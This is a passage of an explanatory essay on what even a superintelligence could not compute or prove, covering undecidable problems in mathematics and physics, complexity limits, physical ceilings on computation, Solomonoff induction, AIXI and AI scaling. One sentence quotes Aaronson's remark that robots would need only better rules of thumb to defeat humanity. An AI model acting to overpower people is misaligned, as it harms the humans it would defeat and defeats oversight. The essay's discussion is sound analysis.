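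The problem is idealised in that it allows numbers of any size. Someone who only wanted solutions below a trillion could in principle try them all. Some narrower classes of equations are also decidable. Carl Ludwig Siegel found a method for all quadratic equations, with any number of unknowns. Hilbert's general question was a natural one for a mathematician to ask, and he asked it decades before Turing defined a computer. But the equation about ZFC comes from encoding a program, and number theorists had no other reason to study it.

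### Covering a floor with tiles

Suppose we have a set of square tiles with coloured edges. We can use as many copies of each tile as we like, but we can't rotate them, and touching edges must match. Robert Berger proved in the 1960s that no program can determine, for every set of tiles, whether they can cover an infinite floor.

In the basic construction, each row of tiles shows a Turing machine's tape at one moment, and the matching rule forces the next row to show the tape one step later. If the machine stops, no tile fits in the next row, so the tiles can cover the floor only if the machine runs forever. The hard part was to make the tiles start a computation, because a floor that showed only blank tape would also match. Berger solved this with tiles that can cover the floor only in patterns that never repeat.

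The tiling problem is undecidable only if the floor is infinite, because a computer could try every arrangement on a finite one. If a set of tiles can't cover the infinite floor, there is some finite square it can't cover. A search would eventually find that square and confirm that the answer is "no", but a "yes" may remain unconfirmed for ever.

Later researchers needed far fewer tiles, using more complicated shapes that can slide but not rotate. Nicolas Ollinger got down to 11 in the plane, according to *Undecidability of translational monotilings* (2023). In that paper, Rachel Greenfeld and Terence Tao showed that a single tile is enough if the number of dimensions can vary from one question to the next. Yang and Zhang proved in *Undecidability of Translational Tiling with Three Tiles* (2024) that three tiles are enough in four dimensions, and described the case of one tile in a fixed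 number of dimensions as a conjecture. An undecidable class can therefore be very simple to describe, although the shapes must be complicated enough to encode a program.

### The spectral gap

The spectral gap of a material is the difference in energy between its lowest state and the next one up. A material is gapped if this difference stays above some fixed size however large the sample is, and gapless if the energies above the lowest state form a continuous range in an infinitely large sample. Whether a material is gapped or gapless affects how it behaves at low temperatures, and physicists have spent decades trying to find out which particular models are gapped.

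Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, proved that no program can do this for every material. They write in Scientific American's *The Unsolvable Problem* that Wolf had half-jokingly suggested proving the undecidability of "something people really care about". Their materials are square grids of particles that interact only with their neighbours, by the same rules everywhere. They encode a computer as follows:

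1. The digits of an angle in the rules specify the program's input, and a quantum computation reads them out.
2. The lowest-energy state contains every step of the computation at once, like a strip of film with all its frames visible. Nothing has to run.
3. A frame in which the program has stopped costs extra energy. One copy of the computation would add too little to matter, so a pattern like Berger's divides the grid into squares of many sizes, with a copy along one edge of each. If the program stops, more and more copies add energy as the grid grows.
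4. The researchers combine this grid with a known gapless material. If the program stops, the extra energy lifts the gapless part out of the way and leaves a gap. Otherwise the whole material is gapless.

Whether a material has a spectral gap is undecidable only for an infinite grid of particles. Physicists usually simulate larger and larger samples and extrapolate, but some theoretical materials look gapless up to a certain size and then suddenly have a gap. No program can work out that size in every case.

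Cubitt told Nature that nobody had previously proved undecidability for a major problem that physicists would want to solve. But he and his colleagues call their models "highly artificial", and each particle must have an enormous number of possible states. Ippoliti and Caprara, in *Undecidability of the spectral gap*, argue that the models don't represent any physical system. As with Hilbert's equations, the examples that make a natural general question undecidable are artificial.

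The examples may also need impossibly exact rules. Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and two others extended the result to chains of particles in 2020. In their chains, markers separate segments where the program can run, and two energies are balanced exactly so that each segment lowers the total energy by a tiny amount. This reduction shrinks extremely fast as segments get longer. In *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026) add a small amount of energy for each marker. However small the added energy, it exceeds the reduction for every segment above some length, so a program that needs a longer segment has the same effect as one that never stops. A computer can then determine whether the chain has a gap by checking chains up to that length.

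This is only one kind of change, and the 2020 researchers argued that the chains would stay undecidable under some other small changes. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia don't know whether the grids are as fragile as the chains, because the grids' tile patterns are much more rigid.

Even when a class is undecidable, a computer can sometimes get part of the answer. *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (2026) defines the gap for an infinite chain with no ends. A program can calculate upper limits as close as we like to the true gap, but no program can do the same with lower limits for every chain. So a computer might show that a chain's gap is tiny but never confirm that it is greater than zero.

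### Fluids that compute

An ideal fluid has no friction and can't be compressed. Cardona, Miranda and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3*, designed a steady flow of such a fluid that can simulate any Turing machine. It is undecidable whether a speck carried by the fluid will ever enter a certain region.

The speck's starting position encodes the machine's tape. If we write the tape's symbols as digits, those on one side of the machine's current square can give one coordinate of a point, and those on the other side the second. When the machine moves along the tape, the digits shift by one place, which stretches distances in one direction and squeezes them in the other. The fluid keeps carrying the speck back to the same disc, and each return completes some of the computation. *Looking at Euler flows through a contact mirror* (2021) adds that it is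 undecidable whether certain paths ever return to their starting point.

The flow must be exact, because a long computation can depend on digits far past the decimal point. In a tank a metre wide, the tenth decimal digit of a position already corresponds to the width of an atom, and a real fluid is made of atoms. The space is also curved in a way that ordinary space isn't. *Turing universality of the incompressible Euler equations and a conjecture of Moore* (2021) gives an alternative with flows that change over time, but its space may have as many as 10<sup>35</sup> dimensions.

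*Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) describes a flow in ordinary flat space that can still compute after some disturbances, as long as they fade quickly enough with distance. This makes precision less of a problem, but the flow has to fill an infinite space.

### The Paris–Harrington theorem

The Paris–Harrington theorem is an example of independence involving only finite collections. Among any six people, there are always three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. Ramsey's theorem generalizes this to groups of any size. For any size we choose, a large enough crowd always contains a group of that size whose members all know one another or are all strangers.

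In 1977 Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington added a condition. If we number the people from 1, the uniform group must have at least as many members as its lowest number. A group numbered 3, 8 and 20 could qualify, but one numbered 4, 8 and 20 would be too small. Under the full theorem, a big enough crowd always contains a suitable group, even with more kinds of relationship and with relationships among more than two people at once.

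Paris and Harrington showed that the theorem is true but that Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, can't prove it. They established the unprovability without encoding a computer, by showing that the theorem implies that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic can't prove if it is consistent. The crowds also have to grow extraordinarily fast. Peano arithmetic can still prove each particular case, because a large enough search would settle it. The only idealisation is that the theorem covers infinitely many cases, with no limit on their size.

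ZFC easily proves the Paris-Harrington theorem, so the theorem is no obstacle to mathematicians, let alone a superintelligence. Paris and Harrington were also looking for a statement that Peano arithmetic can't prove. Goodstein's theorem, about certain sequences of whole numbers, is less contrived. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944, long before Laurie Kirby and Paris showed in 1982 that Peano arithmetic can't prove it.

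### Whether real systems escape

A computer is easier to encode in a broad class of systems than in a narrow one. Tachikawa points out that people can build computers from ordinary mechanical parts, so it is no surprise that the long-term behaviour of mechanical systems in general is undecidable. He proved a similar result for a family of theories about particles in two dimensions. These theories can contain almost any smooth function, so he could write Hilbert's equations into them directly. He doesn't claim that the result is very important. The theories physicists normally use, including the Standard Model of particle physics, allow only a few simple terms, and he doesn't know whether they can encode a computer.

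A more general reply is that real systems are finite, and a computer could in principle calculate the spectral gap of any finite sample. According to Tachikawa, Ippoliti and Caprara therefore consider the undecidability result meaningless for real materials. Tachikawa answers that the calculation would be exponentially hard. For 300 particles with two states each, a straightforward calculation must handle 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

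Tachikawa is right that "computable in principle" may be no help in practice, but the obstacle there is the amount of computation required, not undecidability, and someone who has the sample can measure it. An engineer usually needs an answer only for samples of a realistic size. A gap that would appear only in a sample larger than the Earth makes no difference to anything the engineer builds. Undecidability matters more to a scientist who wants a law that holds for samples of every size. The title of Aaronson's blog post about the spectral gap, *Ask an unbounded question, get an uncomputable answer*, is a good description of the risk in seeking such a law.

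### A theory of everything

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) go much further than these results, arguing that no complete theory of physics can be purely algorithmic. They treat such a theory as a formal system with finitely many axioms, which by Gödel's theorem must leave some truths unproved. They say these truths correspond to physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole. They cite the spectral gap as one of several signs that nature contains undecidable phenomena.

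To solve this, they add a "truth predicate", which marks statements as true even when no program could derive them. They think this predicate is part of nature, so they conclude that the universe can't be a computer simulation.

In *Provability vs. Execution*, a short comment written as a personal research project, Redden (2025) objects that proving things about a process is different from carrying it out. In the Game of Life, simple rules determine which cells on a grid live or die at each step. A computer can follow the rules for as long as we like, yet no program can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. The universe could likewise follow a program step by step without anything having to work out how it will end. To rule out a simulation, Faizal and colleagues would need to find a physical process that no program can imitate, and nobody has found one.

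This objection seems right, and the argument has another gap. Faizal and colleagues define the unprovable truths as truths about whole numbers, but they don't derive any fact about a black hole from them. Their spectral gap example depends on infinite models.

They also expect more of a theory of everything than physicists usually do. *Goedel and Physics* notes that the known undecidable outcomes in physics prevent certain calculations but don't stop anyone from discovering the laws of nature or the most elementary particles. Similarly, a person can know all the rules of chess without knowing who would win a perfect game. A superintelligence might discover every law of physics and still be unable to work out all their consequences.

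### What solved problems show about independence

Mathematics provides some evidence about how many of the questions people actually ask are independent of the usual axioms. If someone proves or disproves a conjecture from those axioms, it wasn't independent of them. So if AI systems could settle nearly every open problem in this way, few of those problems could be independent.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough.

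It is too early to say how many of OpenAI's results are correct. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a version in the proof checker Lean. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI released about half the results without full verification. Checking the rest could be slow, because Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that even a senior mathematician found at least one paper unintelligible.

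If every group of results is correct and settles one problem, the model has solved about 9% of the 4,000 problems, or somewhat more if OpenAI left out some minor successes. At most about 91% of the problems would then be independent, which hardly anyone would have doubted. The model's failures don't show that the remaining problems are independent, because those problems may just be hard.

It would be especially difficult to tell whether some conjectures are undecidable. If Goldbach's conjecture were false, a computer could refute it by finding an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes. So if the conjecture can't be refuted in ZFC, it is true, and anyone who proved it independent of ZFC would also have proved it true.

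Selection weakens the evidence further, because mathematicians tend to work on questions they have some hope of answering, and OpenAI chose which problems to give the model. Even the label "open" can be misleading. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had only found existing solutions, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems, said that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Since the problems had already been solved, GPT-5's answers couldn't provide new evidence about independence.

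Predicting the path of a speck in an ideal fluid is undecidable in general, but that doesn't prevent someone from proving a theorem about fluids as a whole. The proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI announced in September 2026 would be an example, if it holds up. The problem is whether the equations for fluids with friction can break down.

A list of problems chosen in advance would be better evidence of how common undecidable problems are than a collection of successes. Of Hilbert's 23 problems, the continuum hypothesis is independent of ZFC, and the method Hilbert asked for in the tenth doesn't exist. But 23 problems is a small sample, and some were too vague to have a definite answer. Researchers could instead keep a list of several thousand open problems and see how many remain unsolved as AI systems improve. Each solution would lower the maximum share of the list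 that could be independent. If the systems kept getting better at new problems but stopped making progress on the ones left on the list, independence would become a more plausible explanation, though those problems might still be very hard.

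## How much a large increase in computing power buys

A problem that stays unsolved for years may have an ordinary proof that would take too long to find. Lack of time is a far more common obstacle in computing than undecidability. A program could find the shortest route for any travelling salesman, or the best move in any chess position, if it had enough time. More computing power helps with such problems, but how much it helps depends on how quickly the amount of computation needed rises as the problem grows.

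### Cost and size

Suppose a computer can carry out 10<sup>12</sup> steps in the time available, and its owner replaces it with one a million times as powerful:

| Task | Steps, roughly | Largest *n* before | Largest *n* after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up *n* numbers | *n* | 10<sup>12</sup> | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Compare every pair in a list of *n* items | *n*² | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Multiply two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers (matrices) by the school method | *n*³ | 10,000 | 1 million |
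| Try every setting of *n* switches | 2<sup>*n*</sup> | 39 | 59 |
| Try every order of *n* items | *n*! | 14 | 19 |

With a million times the computing power, the matrices can have 100 times as many rows and columns, because 100³ is a million. The search through switch settings can handle only 20 more switches, because each extra switch doubles the number of settings and twenty doublings make about a million. Step counts like *n*² and *n*³ are polynomial, meaning they grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*. A step count of 2<sup>*n*</sup> is exponential, and *n*! grows faster still.

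The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1975. If computing power kept doubling at that rate, then every two years someone trying every setting of a row of on-off switches could add one more switch and still finish in the same time.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) concluded that even exponential improvements in computers can't overcome computational complexity. He expected AI to pass human level within 30 or 40 years, but doubted that its intelligence would then grow exponentially as each machine designed a better one.

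The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, quotes a version of this argument by the writer Ramez Naam. Naam assumes that the work of designing a mind grows as the square of its intelligence, and concludes that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design only a mind 70% as intelligent as itself. This can't be right if the team, at level 1, has just built a mind at level 2. Under the same assumption, a mind at level 2 can do twice the team's work in the same time, so it can build a mind at level 2.8. The next levels are about 3.4 and 3.7, and the series never passes 4. Naam's assumption does prevent runaway growth, but each new mind is still more intelligent than the last.

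The result also depends on each mind having the same time and computers. Gwern objects that a capable AI could get more of both, as people have done. Nobody knows whether the work grows as the square of intelligence or in some other way.

### Worst cases and ordinary cases

Much of complexity theory concerns a problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem has *n* variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find values that satisfy every condition. A proposed solution is quick to check, but nobody knows a polynomial method that always finds one when one exists.

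NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and P is the class of problems it can solve in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would give us one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. Most researchers have long believed that P and NP differ, but Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) reported in late November that the question was still open after 55 years.

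If P and NP differ, every method for 3-SAT is slow on some lists, but those may not be lists that anyone needs to solve. Gwern notes that programs routinely handle planning problems with millions of variables and conditions. The travelling salesman problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT in the worst case, yet programs have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities. By 2007, programs had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible.

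Naam gave protein folding as an example of a problem where the computation needed rises steeply with size. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has since predicted the shapes of a great many proteins without needing to solve the general problem. A protein that took a million years to fold would be useless to a cell, so evolution has mostly left us with proteins that fold easily.

Walsh accepts that much of AI consists of rules of thumb for problems that are intractable in the worst case, but he replies that there are limits on how good such rules can be. He is right about some problems. If every 3-SAT condition mentions three different variables, setting each variable by coin toss satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved in the 1990s that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can be guaranteed to do noticeably better, even when all the conditions can be satisfied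 at once.

*10 quick takes about AGI* goes further than Gwern, claiming that complexity theory gives no practical bounds on what AI or people can do. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues instead that complexity theory is a more reliable basis for judging AI than intuitions about intelligence. Cryptography is a good reason not to dismiss the theory altogether. People who encrypt messages choose their keys at random so that an attacker faces a hard case nearly every time. This works only if the average case is hard, which appears to be true, although nobody has proved it.

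Complexity theory is also little help in comparing people with machines. Gwern quotes Aaronson's remark that if P and NP differ, the limit plausibly applies to human brains as well as computers. Aaronson adds that robots would only need better rules of thumb than ours to defeat humanity.

### Better methods and their limits

A superintelligence could also find faster methods, and a faster method can help more than any likely improvement in hardware. Lecture notes from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics list record worst-case running times for 3-SAT. Trying every setting of *n* variables takes about 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. A method from 1985 takes about 1.618<sup>*n*</sup>, one from 1999 takes 1.3334<sup>*n*</sup>, and one from 2018 takes 1.3280<sup>*n*</sup>. Ignoring some smaller factors, 10<sup>12</sup> steps are enough to try every setting of 39 variables or to run the 2018 method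 on 97. Trying every setting of 97 variables in the same time would take a computer more than 10<sup>17</sup> times as powerful.

All of these costs are still exponential. The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is that every method for 3-SAT has an exponential cost. On 26 October 2026, according to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic each said that one of their AI models had disproved it. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* describes OpenAI's claimed method as counting the solutions exactly in subexponential time, meaning that its cost eventually grows more slowly than any exponential, even 1.0001<sup>*n*</sup>.

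Nobody has yet independently confirmed OpenAI's claimed refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound on the running time, which would still be enough to refute the hypothesis. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams are organising a review, but they wrote that their participation "should not be taken as certification", according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*.

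Even if the proof is correct, the method is useless in its present form. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that the method becomes faster than a naive search only at about 10 million variables. At that size, a naive search takes 2<sup>10,000,000</sup> steps, a number with about three million digits, and the new method must take roughly as many, so no computer could finish either. Impagliazzo told AFP that a first breakthrough usually leads to improvements, so later versions may be more practical.

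The result would also leave P versus NP open, since a subexponential running time can still grow faster than any polynomial. Aaronson now thinks a solution to P versus NP may be approaching, according to *Un matematician celebru este uluit de descoperirile recente făcute cu AI*. But Axios points out that a proof that P equals NP might not provide a useful method. A method that took *n*<sup>100</sup> steps would be polynomial but would need 10<sup>100</sup> steps for a problem of size 10.

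Two other claims from November 2026 are that certain methods can't exist. For a matrix with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 13-by-13 matrix, each written out in full has more than six billion products. A shortcut calculates the determinant of an *n*-by-*n* matrix in about *n*³ steps. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that a paper by an internal Claude model claims to prove that no method using additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in a number of steps limited by any fixed power of *n*. The proof checker Lean accepted the proof, but Anthropic says no human mathematician has checked it.

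The other claim is about matrix multiplication. For two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, the school method needs 1,073,741,824 multiplications of single numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs about 282 million, because the number of multiplications it needs for *n*-by-*n* matrices grows as *n*<sup>2.807</sup>. Later methods lowered the exponent to 2.371. Xataka's *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones* reports that an OpenAI manuscript reached 2.25 in October 2026, and that a second one now claims no method can go lower.

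If both manuscripts are correct, a millionfold increase in computing power would eventually make it possible to multiply matrices about 460 times as large, compared with 100 times for the school method. In that case, no mind, however intelligent, could improve on the exponent behind the 460-fold figure. The evidence is still incomplete. The Russian article *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) says the Lean proof covers only calculations without division, and that the new manuscript doesn't make any computer faster.

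### The physical ceiling

Physics limits how much computing any mind can do. In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit must use at least *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* ln 2 of energy, where *T* is the temperature and *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) estimates that an average modern computer uses millions of times more. Hardware could therefore improve a great deal, but a millionfold improvement would add only 20 switches to the exhaustive search.

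Suppose someone captured the Sun's entire output for a year and used it to run a room-temperature computer at Landauer's limit, erasing one bit for each setting tried. The computer could try about 4 × 10<sup>54</sup> settings, enough to cover every combination of 181 switches. A colder computer could handle a few more switches. Landauer's limit isn't final, though, because Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle avoid erasing anything if each of its steps can be reversed.

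The Bekenstein bound limits memory. A region of radius *R* containing energy *E* can hold at most 2π*ER*/(*ħc* ln 2) bits, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant and *c* is the speed of light. For a kilogram of matter in a ball 10 centimetres in radius, this is about 2.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits. *Emergent biological principles and the computational properties of the universe* also gives a limit on speed, 2*E*/(π*ħ*) elementary operations a second. A kilogram of matter could perform at most about 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second, if all its mass were available as energy for computing.

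Seth Lloyd applied such limits to the observable universe in *Computational capacity of the universe*. He estimated that the universe can have performed no more than about 10<sup>120</sup> operations since it began, on about 10<sup>90</sup> bits, or 10<sup>120</sup> bits if gravity can also store information.

Four hundred yes-or-no variables have 2<sup>400</sup> possible settings, or about 2.6 × 10<sup>120</sup>. If every particle in the universe had done nothing but test settings since the universe began, using one operation per setting, the search would still be unfinished. The exact limit on the number of operations hardly matters, because a limit 100 times higher would allow only six or seven more variables.

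This limits exhaustive search, but another method may find the answer easily. With 10<sup>120</sup> steps, the 2018 method for 3-SAT could handle more than 950 variables in the worst case. Ordinary solvers already handle millions of variables in easier cases.

A quantum computer would raise the limit on search. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum method that searches *N* possibilities in about √*N* steps. For 400 variables it would need about 10<sup>60</sup> steps, well below Lloyd's ceiling, which it would reach at around 800 variables. A millionfold increase in computing power would then allow 40 more variables instead of 20. Researchers have proved that no quantum method can do substantially better if it can only test possible answers.

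Larger quantum speed-ups seem to need problems with a special structure. Peter Shor's method for splitting numbers into prime factors, for instance, depends on finding a repeating pattern. In 2008 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that exponential speed-ups always need some structure, at least when we measure speed by how often the computer consults its input. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026), the company Physical Superintelligence announced a proof on 6 November 2026. An AI system produced the proof and the software Lean checked it, but it hasn't been independently peer reviewed.

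### What unlimited computing would give

Suppose none of these physical limits existed. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method of prediction for a mind with unlimited computing, now called Solomonoff induction. It treats everything the mind has observed as a string of 0s and 1s, and works as follows:

1. Consider every program for a universal machine whose output begins with the observed string.
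2. Give each program a weight of 2<sup>−*ℓ*</sup>, where *ℓ* is its length in bits, so that a program ten bits shorter has 1,024 times the weight.
3. Add up the weights of the programs that print 0 next and of those that print 1. Their proportions are the probabilities of the next digit.

After 01010101, a short program that repeats "01" forever has much more weight than a long one that prints those eight digits and then does something else, so the method would predict a 0 next.

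If a 1,000-bit program produces the data, a mind that uses Solomonoff induction and always bets on the digit with more weight behind it makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the data continue. All the programs together start with a weight of at most 1. Each time the mind is wrong, programs with at least half of the remaining weight were wrong too, and it discards them. After 1,001 mistakes, the remaining weight would be less than 2<sup>−1000</sup>. But the true program alone has a weight of 2<sup>−1000</sup> and the mind never discards it, so the mind can't make that many mistakes.

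Solomonoff also proved a bound for data that involve chance. If we square the difference between his method's probability and the true one at each step, and add up these squares forever, the expected total is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program that calculates the true probabilities. For a 1,000-bit program, the expected total is at most 347, so the method's probability is wrong by 0.1 or more at no more than about 35,000 steps on average, even if the data never end.

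But no program can carry out Solomonoff induction. To calculate the weights exactly, it would have to know which programs will print another digit and which will run for ever without printing one, and that is a form of the halting problem. A program can get closer to the exact weights by running more programs for longer, but in general it can't tell how close it is.

Marcus Hutter extended the method from prediction to action in 2000. His ideal agent, AIXI, receives observations and rewards from the world, and scores each plan π by adding up

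2<sup>−*ℓ*(*q*)</sup> × *R*(π, *q*)

over every program *q* that fits what it has seen so far. Here *ℓ*(*q*) is the length of the program, and *R*(π, *q*) is the total reward that the plan would earn, up to some final date, if *q* described the world. AIXI follows the plan with the highest score. A plan can include instructions for reacting to new observations, so AIXI can work out in advance when an experiment would be worth its cost.

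AIXI is uncomputable for the same reason as Solomonoff induction. Hutter also described a computable version that considers only programs up to *l* bits long and runs each for at most *t* steps. It needs about *t* × 2<sup>*l*</sup> steps to choose each action. If *l* is 400, about the number of bits in a fifty-letter sentence in a text file, a single choice would take more computing than Lloyd estimated the universe has done in its whole history.

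Even an uncomputable mind needs data. There are 2<sup>1000</sup> strings of 1,000 bits. If each is equally likely to describe the world, and each yes-or-no observation rules out half of those left, the mind needs 1,000 observations to find the right one. More thinking can't replace these observations, because all the remaining strings fit the evidence equally well. Predictions also depend on how precise the data are, so even AIXI could forecast the weather only as far ahead as its instruments allowed.

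AIXI may also fail to collect the data it needs. The weights depend on the choice of universal machine, since a program that is short for one machine may be long for another. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed that some choices of machine make AIXI act very badly. For example, AIXI might start out nearly certain that any action except sitting still would end its rewards forever. It would then sit still and never find out that it was wrong. The guarantee about prediction still holds, but it covers only predictions about the observations AIXI actually receives.

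### Why a short program can't learn everything

In *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg proved that a short learning program can't do nearly as well as Solomonoff induction, however clever the program or fast the computer. Any program that always produces a prediction of the next digit can be used to generate a string by printing the opposite of whatever it predicts. The predictor gets every digit of this string wrong. Yet if the predictor is short, so is the program that generates the string, since it needs only the predictor and a few extra instructions.

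So a predictor of 1,000 bits fails completely on some string that a program of little more than 1,000 bits can produce. Some predictors can eventually learn every string of complexity up to a million bits, but they must contain about a million bits themselves. Legg also showed that a given formal system can't prove that any particular predictor has this ability once the complexity passes a certain level.

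As with Chaitin's theorem about Omega, the limit here is information, which a faster computer doesn't supply. But an AI system can become a longer program by learning. A trained language model contains billions of numbers derived from its training data, so the short program that trained it is only a tiny part of the final predictor. It would still fail to predict Legg's contrived strings, though these may be unrelated to anything people want to predict.

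The no-free-lunch theorems seem to rule out much more. David Wolpert, who also proved the theorems about inference devices, published versions for learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, for search in 1997. The versions for learning show, roughly, that no method of predicting unseen cases does better than any other when averaged over every possible world. For example, a method might have to predict the third digit of a three-digit binary string from the first two. There are eight such strings, and each pair of first digits is followed by a 0 in one string and a 1 in another, so any method is right for exactly four of the eight.

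The usual reply is that our world isn't a random choice from all possible worlds. Nearly all long strings have no pattern, and fewer than one in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. But ordinary photographs and texts compress to a fraction of their size, and physicists can describe the motion of every planet with a few equations. A method that looks for simple patterns has worked well in this world, though it would do badly in some imaginable ones. The theorems also apply to human minds, so they give no reason to doubt that a superintelligence could understand the actual world much better than people do.

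### What extra computing does for today's AI

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula to its average error:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>0.34</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>0.28</sup>

*N* is the number of adjustable values in the model, *D* is the amount of training text, and *A* and *B* are constants. *E* is the error that would remain however large *N* and *D* became, since nobody can always guess the next word. If developers divide their computing power sensibly between a larger model and more text, a millionfold increase reduces the rest of the error to about an eighth of its original size. A 2024 reanalysis puts it at about a twelfth. Both figures come from extending the formula well beyond the experiments behind it, and neither can be used to predict which new abilities a model gains as its error falls.

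More computing power can also let a model think longer about each question. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord studied charts that OpenAI published for its o1 model. Using about 100 times as much computing per question raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from roughly 20% to 80%. Ord estimated that OpenAI would need about 10,000 times as much trial-and-error training to get the same improvement.

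Better methods can matter more than extra computing power. In a 2025 study, before their comparison of AI with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues tested how persuasive different AI models were. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points to the average change in people's opinions. Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. But computing power also provides the writing speed that gave AI its advantage over the coached debaters.

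The contributions of hardware and methods are hard to separate over a longer period. An earlier estimate was that better methods made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested many of these improvements one at a time in small models, and could account for less than a factor of 10. They estimated that the improvements they hadn't tested added less than another factor of 10.

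Most of the remaining gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The transformer's advantage grows with computing power, so it would have saved much less computing on the computers of 2012. A developer who kept the LSTM would have gained much less from the more powerful computers of 2023.

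## Whether lesser minds can follow what greater minds find

If minds differ only in speed and memory, as Deutsch thinks, a slower mind could learn anything that a faster one discovers, given enough time and a good teacher. But there would be some discoveries that no teacher could get across to a lesser mind if minds differ in kind. For most of history people couldn't test this on themselves, because they had no greater mind to learn from. Programs now beat the best human players at chess and Go, so researchers can try to teach people what the programs have found.

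### Checking, using and understanding

Following a discovery can mean using it, checking that it is correct, or understanding why it holds. For example, the first *n* odd numbers always add up to *n*², so 1 + 3 = 2² and 1 + 3 + 5 = 3². Anyone who has read this rule can use it to work out that the first fifty odd numbers add up to 2,500. Someone who knows algebra can check it by adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, to *n*², which gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)².

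A square of dots shows why the rule holds. Each odd number is an L-shaped border that turns the square into the next larger one. A person who sees this can solve problems the rule doesn't cover. For example, the odd numbers from 11 to 19 must add up to 75, because they are the borders that turn a square of 25 dots into a square of 100.

People often use things they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. Biologists now use the protein shapes that AlphaFold predicts, but Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, say its discoveries have not yet given people new intuitions. They also call these discoveries "unlearnable", which is too strong, because the fact that people haven't learned something yet doesn't show that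 they can't.

The AI researcher Donald Michie reserved his highest grade of machine learning, ultra-strong learning, for machines that teach people well enough to improve their performance. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) measures this by testing two groups on examples that neither has seen before. The measure is the average score of people who studied the machine's explanations minus the average score of people who studied the same material without them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a harder test for science, which is whether scientists who learn from an AI can then solve problems or design experiments that were beyond them before.

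### What checking costs

A person who read one step every second, without sleeping, would need about 32,000 years to read a proof of 10<sup>12</sup> steps. A program that checked a billion steps a second would finish in 17 minutes. The person could then read the core of the program, which can be short, and decide whether to trust the program.

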